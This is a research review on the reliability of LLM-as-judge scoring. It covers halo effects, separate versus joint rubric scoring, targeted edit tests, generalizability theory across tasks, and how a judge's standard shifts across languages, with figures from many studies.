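A better test would first remove the correlation that comes from real quality. *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking, does this with a many-facet Rasch model. The *residual* is the difference between a judge's actual score and the score the model predicts. If a judge repeatedly scores essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, the residuals are correlated and the judge shows halo.

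On 977 Brazilian exam essays with five dimensions each, the raw correlations between a judge's dimension scores averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. Much of this correlation arose because some essays were better than others. The residual correlations, which account for those differences in quality, averaged between 0.15 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.26 over twelve judges. Three Claude Sonnet models and Llama 4 Maverick had some of the lowest residual correlations, between 0.15 and 0.20, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49.

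Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered the hypothesis that judges would show more halo than trained human raters, by more than 0.10. The Brazilian essays had no identified raters, so the comparison used the trained raters of two sets of English essays. Their halo averaged 0.148, and the judges' was 0.116 higher, just enough to support the hypothesis.

That comparison used one set of essays for the judges and others for the people, so Sunkavalli later had eleven judges score the English essays on the same traits that people had scored. This time Sunkavalli analyzed all the raters together for each set, and the result reversed.

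| English essays | People, analyzed alone | The same people, analyzed with the judges | Judges, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. But the two analyses used the same human scores and differed in their estimates of each essay's quality, which the model uses to calculate the residuals.

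Suppose two people give an essay a 5 on every trait and eleven judges give it a 3. If the analysis includes only the people, the model predicts scores of about 5, so their actual scores barely differ from the predictions, even if both people were influenced by the same halo effect. If the analysis includes everyone, the judges outnumber the people and pull the estimate of the essay's quality closer to 3. The people's scores are then higher than predicted on every trait, which looks like halo even if they noticed a real strength that the judges missed. This is probably why the two baselines give opposite impressions.

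Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first. A new study would need to fix the set of raters and the method of analysis in advance.

For fixed rubrics, the difference between the two sets of essays matters more than the difference between people and judges. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, and the people's was also higher on the second set in both analyses. The two sets had different traits, and some of those in set 8 may have been harder to tell apart. Still, a score for a single trait seems to have reflected general impression more on the second set than on the first, which is similar to the difference in h between memos and letters.

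### Scoring one dimension at a time

When a judge scores all the dimensions in one reply, its impression of one can easily affect its scores on the others, which is known as a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore had six inexpensive judges score each dimension in a separate request. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Feuer and colleagues also compared joint and separate scoring, and found that the models' ratings changed greatly while their order stayed much the same. Separate scoring can therefore matter a lot for comparing score levels between tasks, even when it doesn't matter for a leaderboard.

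*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, compares the verdicts that open-weight models gave on each criterion alone with those they gave when judging several criteria together. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of criteria. Because each medical conversation had up to ten criteria, all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. When the researchers repeated the same request with a different random seed, at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same, so random variation alone does not explain these changes.

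The effect was larger for broad dimensions. On FLASK, where the judge scored three skills from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave the same score both ways only 70% of the time. FLASK's three skills vary by prompt, so a judge may score completeness alongside different skills on different tasks, and the completeness score could change for that reason alone.

The researchers then trained the models to give the same verdicts when scoring the dimensions together as when scoring each one separately. Qwen3-32B's agreement rose from 70% to 84% on FLASK but did not improve on HealthBench. This training makes a judge more consistent, but it treats the separate verdict as correct. If the judge applies the wrong meaning of completeness when scoring it alone, the training will preserve that error.

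Newer judges may be less sensitive to whether criteria are scored separately or together. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-rated texts. They scored criteria separately in their main runs to avoid halo, then repeated the work with the whole rubric in one request. Their main conclusions, about whether cheaper classifiers could replace these judges, held in both formats. But they compared accuracy, which could stay about the same even if halo increased, if the qualities being scored usually go together.

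### Changing one quality at a time

Editing a response to change only one quality avoids the problem that good responses tend to be good in every way. Adding spelling mistakes to a memo doesn't change how much law it covers, so its completeness score should stay the same.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran this test on 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. They made 18 kinds of edit, each meant to harm one quality, and asked GPT-3.5 to score the texts on 11 qualities before and after. Forty human annotators checked a sample to see which scores each edit should affect. In one summary, a man named Josh wants to buy a tablet, and a friend tells him that other brands are better than Apple. In an edited version, the friend says that Apple is the best brand, which makes the summary false but leaves it just as fluent.

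| Edit | Quality it should harm | Average fall in that score | Average fall in another score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | Fluency, 2.80 |
| Misspell words | Grammar | 3.65 | Coherence, 1.16 |
| Add unsupported details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | Fluency, 0.27 |
| Swap sentences | Coherence | 0.15 | Grammar, 0.17 |
| Delete a sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | Fluency, 0.05 |

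A contradiction lowered the judge's fluency score about three-quarters as much as it lowered the non-contradiction score. Unsupported details had a much more specific effect, so the judge could keep some qualities apart. But deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness score, although the annotators agreed that it should.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended changes but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. More capable judges may therefore detect more errors and then lower the scores for every quality. More detailed definitions made the scores for different qualities somewhat less alike but hardly changed how GPT-3.5 responded to the edits. Hu and colleagues found similar confusion even when they left the criterion blank. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. They suggest that the judges evaluated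 texts in a default way whatever the criterion was, and penalized bad grammar and contradictions heavily.

A judge can also be more sensitive to one part of a dimension than to another. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges noticed two kinds of overclaiming. Some edits widened the *scope* of a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others increased its *strength*, for instance by deleting a "may". At thresholds where the judges ignored at least 90% of harmless edits, they noticed 38% of the changes in scope and 26% of the changes in strength. All seven judges noticed changes in scope more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of them, noticed 63% of the changes in scope and 50% of the changes in strength.

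These judges' overclaiming scores would mostly reflect whether claims are too broad in scope. If writers of medical answers tend to exaggerate by dropping qualifications, and writers of market reports by generalizing from a few companies, the judges would be more lenient with the medical answers, even though the rubric defines overclaiming the same way for both.

It is hard to make an edit that leaves a quality unchanged. Chen and colleagues had planned to include padding and extra explanation among the harmless edits, but dropped both because their three annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits changed the claim. For extra explanation, pairs of annotators agreed only 40% of the time. People evidently disagree about where some qualities end, so some of a judge's apparent confusion may come from the concept itself.

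### What existing labels can reveal

Comparing a judge with existing labels is much cheaper than making and checking edits, but it may not reveal these problems. Chen and colleagues' programs, which reproduced most of MT-Bench's human votes from surface clues such as length and formatting, also did better than chance on three other sets of labels. The abstract gives a range of 55–67% for five public sets of labels, but only four of the sets contain pairs of answers:

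| Labels | Pairs predicted correctly (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

RewardBench, a benchmark for the models that score answers during training, shows how hard it is to remove such clues. Its designers tried to stop longer answers from winning, but now the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench came closest to chance. Its designers produced answers at three levels of style and compared them in every combination, which makes style much less useful as a clue.

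Agreement with these labels is weak evidence that a judge can tell completeness from style. To test this, a developer needs labels for each dimension on responses that are good in one way and bad in another. The figures don't prove that the existing labels are wrong, since a longer answer may be better because it contains more, and people may sincerely prefer it.

### Evidence from newer judges

Most of the judges in the edit tests are small or old. More recent evidence comes from a related task, judging whether an image has been edited as requested. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with cues meant to leave the quality of the edit unchanged. The judges scored three dimensions: whether the edit followed the instruction, how well it was done, and whether it preserved the rest of the image.

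The researchers counted a change in score only if it was larger than both the change caused by a sham cue and the judge's ordinary variation between repeated runs. This standard was met by 34 of 55 combinations for edit quality, 32 of 55 for preserving detail, and half of those for following the instruction. An appeal to popular opinion affected most judges on most dimensions, while the effect of changing color saturation never met the standard.

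A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture affected scores more than any other visual cue, for every judge and on every dimension. A stray sticker might reasonably lower the score for preserving detail, but it is much harder to see why it should affect the score for following an instruction to, say, change the color of a car. This suggests that current judges still let one feature influence several scores, at least with images. Measuring how often they confuse coherence with completeness in text would require repeating Hu and colleagues' test on current models.

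## What happens when one rubric or judge is moved between tasks and domains

Most of the studies so far looked at one kind of text at a time. When a developer moves a rubric from memos to letters, the scores usually change, and the change may come from the systems, the tasks or the judges. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published in 1972, is a method for estimating how much each contributes.

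### Splitting scores into their sources

An analyst first decides what the scores should distinguish, which is called the *object of measurement*. On a leaderboard, this is the system. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, it is the learner's response. The other things that vary, such as tasks and judges, are called *facets*. The analyst wants to know whether other equally acceptable tasks and judges would have given similar scores.

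Suppose two judges use the same rubric on two systems and give these average scores for completeness:

| | Memos, judge 1 | Memos, judge 2 | Letters, judge 1 | Letters, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| System B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

System A averages 3.8 and system B 3.4, so A leads by 0.4 overall. Its lead is 0.6 on memos but 0.2 on letters, and this difference between tasks is a *system-by-task* interaction. Judge 1 averages 3.3 and judge 2 averages 3.9, so judge 1 is 0.6 points stricter overall. The gap is 1.0 on memos but 0.2 on letters, which is a *rater-by-task* interaction.

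System A is 0.2 above the overall average of 3.6 and system B is 0.2 below it, so systems contribute 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance. By the same method, tasks contribute 0.25, judges 0.09, the judge-by-task interaction 0.04 and the system-by-task interaction 0.01. Systems therefore account for only 9% of the total variance of 0.43, and tasks for 58%. A real analysis would need many more systems, tasks and judges, and would estimate random error.

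The rater-by-task term is another way of looking at differential rater functioning, and would include the shifts in severity between essay sets in *LLM Judges as Raters*. As before, it leaves out any strictness that all the judges share, which goes into the task term.

The system-by-task term is ambiguous too. System A may have a larger advantage on memos than on letters, or the judges may have scored memos for coverage and letters for warmth. Either way, relying on one average for both tasks is risky when the term is large.

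When the same judges score two systems on the same prompts, only the interactions that involve the system can change their ranking. These interactions make up the *relative error*. When a system's score is compared with a fixed pass mark, all the error terms matter, and together they make up the *absolute error*.

### One scoring guide for stories and emails

In education, the object of measurement is usually a student, and the student-by-task term is often large. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao reported in 1993 that the choice of tasks was the main source of measurement error in mathematics and science performance assessments. A student who does well on one experiment may do badly on the next, and adding more markers does not reduce that variation.

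Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied the method to human and language model raters. Thirty American college students studying Chinese each wrote two picture-based stories and two email replies. Two trained examiners and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6 using the same official guidelines. The table gives some of the variances for the overall scores.

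| Source of variance | Stories, people | Stories, models | Emails, people | Emails, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Student by prompt | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Rater by prompt | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student by rater by prompt, plus random error | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

When models marked the emails, the student-by-prompt variance was larger than the variance between students, so a student's mark depended more on how they did on the particular email than on how well they wrote emails in general. The models also disagreed about which prompt's emails deserved lower marks, whereas the two examiners hardly disagreed.

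Agreement between raters on a single prompt hides this problem. The examiners' marks for the same email had an estimated correlation of 0.850. But one examiner's mark for one email had a reliability of only 0.535 as a measure of how well a student writes emails in general. For models the figures were 0.651 and 0.289. A developer who validates a judge on one prompt could similarly overestimate how well its scores generalize to other prompts.

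The study also has some evidence in favor of fixed rubrics. Task completion, one of the three dimensions in the guidelines, is similar to completeness, and its requirements depend on the task. A top score required a story to cover all four pictures and an email to answer every question. Even so, the dimension put students in much the same order on both types of writing. The published variances and covariances imply that the correlation between students' underlying task completion on stories and on emails was about 0.90 when people marked them and 0.96 when models did.

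These correlations are rough estimates, since the study had only 30 students and two prompts of each type. The same calculation for the models' scores on delivery gives a correlation slightly above 1, which is impossible. The correlations also don't measure intercepts, so they don't establish that a 4 for an email was equivalent to a 4 for a story.

### One rubric on four sets of questions

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) made the system the object of measurement. Nine judges used one general rubric to score answers from about 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5, scoring each answer three times. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (a test of instruction-following) and a new set Anand selected because systems' scores on it varied widely. The judges and rubric were the same across the four question sets, and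 the systems were nearly the same, so differences between the results should come mostly from the questions.

The reliability of a ranking of systems is

reliability = S / (S + SQ/q + SJ/j + R/(qj))

S is the variance between systems, SQ the system-by-question variance, SJ the system-by-judge variance, and R the remaining interaction and random error when each judge scores once. The numbers of questions and judges are q and j. On MT-Bench, S was 0.044 and SQ was 0.286, more than six times as large. With 80 questions, SQ/q is only 0.0036. But SJ was about 0.029, and with a single judge, adding questions doesn't reduce it. Reliability therefore can't exceed 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029) = 0.60.

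| Questions | Share of variance between systems | Maximum reliability with one judge (nine-judge panel) | Maximum reliability with one judge (six current judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's selected set | 16.6% | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The six-judge column is the better guide to current practice, because the full panel included an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate. In that column, a single current judge can rank systems reliably on three of the four sets. But the same judge with the same rubric is clearly less reliable on MT-Bench than on Arena-Hard, so a reliability figure from one set of questions doesn't apply to another.

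The relative size of a point also differed between the two sets. The systems' average scores spanned 2.63 points on the selected set but 1.09 on MT-Bench, so a half-point lead covers almost half the range on MT-Bench and less than a fifth on the selected set.

The scores may also have reflected different things on different sets. On the public benchmarks, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher (correlations of 0.21 to 0.25). On the selected set, where the questions explicitly limited format and length, the correlation was −0.004. Perhaps the judges rewarded length itself when the question didn't limit it, in which case a 4 partly measures verbosity on the public benchmarks but not on the selected set. Or longer answers may really be better when a question sets no limit. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right, because the rubric gave only one overall score.

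Anand then had four judges compare each system's answer with GPT-4o-mini's and pick the better one. The maximum reliability with one judge rose to 0.986, although this estimate is based on only 11 systems. Judges seem to agree much more on which systems win than on how many points they deserve. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

### What low agreement can mean

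Many researchers simply check how well a judge agrees with people on each task. Lower agreement on a new task could mean that the judge's scores are noisier there, that the responses vary less in quality, or that the judge and the people are scoring different things.

These explanations can produce the same correlation between a judge's scores and true quality. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the quality of memos and 0.5 points for the judge's random error. The correlation is then 0.89. Any one of three changes would lower it to 0.60 on letters: the standard deviation of the error rises to 1.33, the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.375, or the judge scores warmth instead of coverage and the two have a correlation of 0.67.

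A judge can give the same answer different scores on repeated runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. Variation between repeated scores of the same answer made up 44.7% of the variance, so if one answer scored 8 and another scored 9 on a single run, that was weak evidence that the first was worse. Both judges are small, old models, and averaging several runs would remove most of this error.

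When systems are close in quality, their scores spread less. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to differences between systems on the selected questions fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. The judges and rubric were the same, but the models were closer together in quality.

It is harder to show that a rubric's meaning has changed. One sign is that judges agree with one another but not with people, even after correcting for noise.

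### The same answers on different dimensions

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) collected the data for such a check in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They rated every answer on task quality, which depended on checkable requirements, and on hallucinations and linguistic acceptability, which the paper classes as subjective.

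| Dimension | Judge with person | Person with person | Judge with judge | Judges with people, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.58 |

The judges' agreement with people, as a percentage of people's agreement with each other, was 88% on task quality, 66% on hallucinations, and 58% on linguistic acceptability.

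The last column shows the published judge–person correlation after a standard correction, which divides it by the square root of the product of the other two correlations. This estimates how well the judges' shared opinion would match the people's if there were enough raters for individual errors to cancel out. If judges and people scored the same quality, the result would be close to 1, even if the scores were noisy and the answers varied little. On linguistic acceptability it is only 0.58, so the five judges appear to share a standard that differs from the people's, and adding more judges like them would not close the gap.

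The design is strong because the answers, judges and people were the same throughout, but it compares dimensions rather than tasks. The results suggest that it is safer to leave a dimension to a model judge when its requirements can be checked. They don't show whether any of the dimensions would keep its meaning on memos and letters.

### The same judge on different tasks

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a study mainly about how advertising affects people's impressions of a chatbot, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to judge three very different tasks. Participants worked with a model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results on four dimensions per task. To validate its scores, three people scored 54 submissions for each task.

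| Task | Dimensions | Judge with average of three people | Person with person | Judge with people, corrected for noise in people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Accuracy, similarity, style, overall resemblance | 0.575 | 0.387 | 0.71 |
| Job message | Naturalness, professionalism, persuasiveness, quality | 0.171 | 0.280 | 0.23 |
| Acronyms | Amusement, novelty, coherence, benignness | 0.156 | 0.226 | 0.23 |

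Morabito and colleagues say the judge's correlations were low on the message and the acronyms because those tasks are subjective, and they point out that people also agreed less on them. They conclude that, overall, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.301 and 0.298).

That comparison favors the judge, because the judge was compared with an average of three people while each person was compared with one other person. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, using the average of three raters would have raised the judges' correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human level. The gap between the picture task and the other tasks remains large after correcting for noise in the human averages (last column of the table). Task subjectivity, meaning disagreement between people, therefore explains only part of the fall.

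A narrow range of job messages may explain some of the rest, since most participants submitted one very close to the model's own draft. The samples are also small. With 54 submissions, a correlation of 0.171 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.4. The study can't show that a dimension changed its meaning, because every task had its own dimensions. But it does show a risk in reusing a judge across tasks, since a developer who had validated GPT-5 only on the pictures would have trusted it too much on the acronyms.

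Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared many more judges. They had 21 models choose the better of two answers on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct. They ranked the models on each benchmark by chance-corrected agreement with the labels. In the full results, the largest change in rank between benchmarks was 15 places, for Llama 3.3 70B, which came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The abstract gives the largest change as 14 places.

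Rankings on MT-Bench exaggerate such changes. Agreement for all 21 judges was between 0.376 and 0.511, so judges next to each other in the ranking were less than one percentage point apart on average, and a small difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, agreement ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

Compression doesn't explain everything, though. Llama was within 5 points of the best judge on MT-Bench but 59 points behind on JudgeBench, probably in part because the benchmarks test different abilities. MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred, and a judge can predict preferences fairly well without being able to check a proof. Consistent with this, the judges' ranks on JudgeBench have a correlation of about 0.89 with their ranks on RewardBench, but only about 0.50 with their ranks on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first or second on all three.

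### Judges that differ mainly by an offset

The best evidence that judges can behave consistently across tasks comes from *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Meta. It contains 820 problems in seven categories, including logic, world knowledge, spatial reasoning and communication. Experts wrote separate criteria for 528 of the problems, with a median of six per problem, and the rest have a single correct answer. Five judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored answers from 53 model configurations, including some answers people had written with AI help.

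Patel and colleagues fitted this model to the scores:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + ε

Here y is the score on a log-odds scale, θ is the system's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is the discrimination, which acts as a loading, and γ is the judge's leniency. Each judge has one γ for all 820 problems. If different judges were lenient on different kinds of problem, the model would fit badly and the judges would disagree about which problems were hard.

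The judges mostly agreed. When Patel and colleagues fitted the model separately to each judge's scores, the estimates of difficulty had an average correlation of 0.911 between judges, and those of discrimination 0.910. The estimates of ability correlated at 0.996. But the judges differed in leniency, with raw averages up to 8.2 percentage points apart. On the log-odds scale the gap was 1.10, about a third of the distance between the weakest and strongest systems.

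Subtracting a single correction for each judge, γ, removed most of this effect. Without it, using one judge alone could shift the estimated abilities by an average of up to 0.36 on the log-odds scale. With it, the average shift was at most about 0.06. No system moved more than three places from its position in the joint ranking, whichever judge was used. The γ values apply only to these five judges, so a new judge would need its own.

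Systems' abilities were also fairly stable across categories. A system's score in one category was typically within a few tenths of a log-odds unit of its overall score, and most categories preserved the overall ranking. Patel and colleagues caution that a typical problem draws on several kinds of reasoning, so the categories are less distinct than their names suggest. The systems also ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Pro, and such a wide range makes high correlations more likely.

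The judges' verdicts on individual criteria also agreed well, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.816. Kappa varied from 0.868 on quantitative problems to 0.682 on problems about following constraints. Patel and colleagues describe the constraint problems as subjective, but some of the disagreement may instead be noise from miscounted words. One of their sample problems asks for five explanations of exactly 100 words each, which is an objective requirement, and the study of earnings calls found that models often miscount words.

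The constraint problems were also among the easiest, which can lower kappa by itself. Suppose two judges give the same verdict on 90% of criteria. If each judge passes half of them, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each passes 85%, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.61, even though the judges still agree on 90% of criteria.

*GIM* is strong evidence that different judges apply the same criteria similarly across a wide range of problems, but its criteria are much more specific than a dimension like completeness. For a question about a letter from 1955 with a ZIP code in its address, one criterion is that the response "Notes that ZIP codes did not exist in 1955." Experts had already decided what a good answer to each problem needed, whereas a judge using a fixed rubric has to decide that itself. The comparison also used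 no human scores, so if all five judges were more lenient on one category, that category would look easier.

More specific descriptions also helped in a study of a single profession. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) compares model judges with experts on three collections of counseling sessions. When the judges used items quoted directly from a rating scale, such as empathy, their correlations with the experts were unstable from one collection to another. The correlations were more stable when the judges scored counseling techniques, with each level described as behavior. At least 99% of the scores were within one point of the most common level, so a narrow range may have caused some of the instability. Still, the result suggests that a fixed rubric is more likely to carry over if it describes what the judge should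 look for.

### The test that is still missing

No published study appears to have fitted a multi-group invariance model to one fixed rubric across dissimilar tasks. Researchers have used such models on related questions. For example, *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests all four levels of invariance between real survey respondents and respondents simulated by a language model.

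Each existing data set lacks something the test needs. Anand's has hundreds of thousands of judgments from one rubric, but only one overall score per judgment. *GIM* has several scores per response, but the criteria change with every problem. Song and colleagues used the same three dimensions on stories and emails, which comes much closer, but 30 students are too few for a factor model. A developer with a model judge could collect the missing data fairly cheaply by having it score both memos and letters on the same sub-questions.

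## Whether a rubric keeps its meaning in other languages and cultures

Researchers can test whether a judge's standard changes more closely across languages than across tasks, because they can give the judge almost the same response in two languages. A legal memo can be translated into Korean, for example, but it can't be turned into a condolence letter without becoming a different response.

Even so, several things can change at once. The rubric's words may lack exact equivalents, so a Korean definition of completeness may be slightly stricter or looser than the English one. Ideas about what makes a good answer also differ. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) asked native Estonian speakers to rate customer-support chats that language models had written under English instructions to use a professional tone. The raters often found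 the result too formal for an Estonian chat. The judge may also be worse at reading the other language and miss omissions that it would catch in English. Finally, the responses themselves may be worse, since models have usually learned from far more English than Estonian.

If a judge gives different scores to faithful translations of the same response, differences in quality can explain little of the gap. The gap could still come from the wording of the rubric, local norms or the judge's command of the language. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one at a time.

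### Changing only the language of the rubric

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the same Korean support dialogues using the same rubric in English and in Korean. The rubric had 12 criteria, such as whether the helper asked about the client's situation before giving advice. Chance-corrected agreement between models from different companies was 0.745 with the English rubric and 0.687 with the Korean one.

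The size of the gap depended on grammar. Han and Kim wrote each criterion as a plain requirement, as a negation with the same meaning, with a condition, and with an exception. On 144 short dialogues constructed for the test, agreement was as follows:

| Form of the criterion | Korean rubric | English rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requirement | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negation | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| With a condition | 0.64 | 0.73 |
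| With an exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In one case, the Korean criterion used a double negative, meaning that "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, then ruled that this violated the criterion. It gave the right verdict for the plain Korean version and for both English versions. The error seems to come from difficulty with Korean double negatives rather than from a different idea of good counseling.

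Claude wrote the criteria and the 144 short dialogues, and translated another 60 English dialogues between real people. No person reviewed its work before the experiment, so some of the Korean may be awkward. Most of the fall for negations came from five of the 12 criteria. Better judges may have less trouble. Claude Opus 5.5 gave different verdicts on the plain and negated Korean versions in only 3.5% of cases, although it was allowed to reason for longer. A developer can avoid much of the problem by writing criteria as plain requirements.

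Translating a rubric can also shift the scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), four open-weight judges gave more than a million scores from 1 to 5 to texts in 27 languages, using nine prompt styles. When the researchers translated the instructions and rubric into the language of the text, Gemma 3's average score rose by 0.83, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32 and those of two Qwen models fell by 0.20 and 0.10. On Yoruba texts, Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points, more than half the range of the scale. Any correction would depend on both the judge and the language, so a developer could not fix this by adding the same number to every score.

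The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance across all scores and prompt style only 1.2%, but the interaction between them explained 5.6%. A prompt that raises one judge's scores may therefore lower another's.

Gemma's rise may have little to do with language, though. With the basic English prompt, it gave far lower scores than the other judges, for example 2.29 on question answering, and every other style of prompt raised its scores into their range. The translated prompt may have raised them just by being different. The Catalan version printed in the paper also leaves out the English prompt's instruction to score each dimension before giving an overall score. Poor translation can't explain everything, because the Persian prompt was one of the few that native speakers had checked, and it still lowered Aya's scores by 1.19.

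Translating a rubric can also make almost no difference to scores. When a native speaker translated Chung and Freienthal's judging instructions into Estonian, GPT-5 mini's average scores changed by less than 0.05.

### Changing the language of the response

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, kept the rubric in English and gave five judges parallel texts, covering 25 languages and five tasks in all. Every text was a reference answer, such as the known solution to a math problem or a human-written summary, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them in every language.

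They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement among several raters for chance, and treated each language as a separate rater. Their abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the averages in their full results are lower, at 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These figures suggest near-chaos, but kappa can be low just because a judge accepts nearly everything, as with the easy problems in *GIM*. The published acceptance rates and kappas make it possible to work out how often the verdicts in two languages actually matched:

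| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3, question answering | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 gave the most consistent verdicts of the three models, although its kappa was only about a quarter of GPT-4o's. Mehrabi and colleagues saw the same effect in their data and call it an artifact of kappa's correction for chance agreement. Llama was inconsistent even without that correction, giving different verdicts on the same answer in two languages 31% of the time.

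More detailed instructions did not help. When Fu and Liu described each grade at length, GPT-4o's kappa on question answering fell from 0.32 to 0.22, though its average grade also rose slightly, which can lower kappa by itself. All five judges are now old models, and because the experiment included no bad answers, it cannot show whether judges are too lenient with them in some languages.

More recently, *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reported that judges changed 10–14% of their verdicts when the language of the material changed but its content did not. The judges had explicit instructions not to favor any language. An error rate of that size matters little when one system is much better than another, but it could reverse the ranking of two systems of similar quality.

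Real differences between responses can be much larger than these errors. In Mehrabi and colleagues' data, language explained 32.5% of the variance in scores for translations. One of their translation data sets contained machine translations, whose quality varied between languages, and the others contained human translations. When they left out the machine translations, language explained only 3.0%. The judges gave most of the human translations high marks, which also left less room for variation, but much of the original difference probably came from the quality of the translations. Low scores in Hausa or Yoruba therefore don't necessarily mean that the judge made an error.

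### Same settings, different texts

Parallel answers are hard to find for open-ended tasks. As a looser control, Chung and Freienthal had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with the same settings for industry, type of problem and length. GPT-5 mini scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. If the judge's standards stayed the same across languages, the six models should have ranked in roughly the same order in each.

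The rankings in the three languages were similar for grammar, readability and fluency. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.70 between the languages. For coherence, the paper reports that the rankings did not agree, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.

The average scores in the same paper don't support the claim about coherence. They rank the six models as follows:

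| Rank | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 (tied) |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | |
| 3 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| 4 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
| 5 | Command R | Command R | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 6 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Command R |

These rankings imply a tau of 0.8 or more for every pair of languages, and an appendix also describes the coherence rankings for Finnish and Hungarian as stable. Unless the discrepancy can be explained, this study is not good evidence that coherence fails to carry over between languages.

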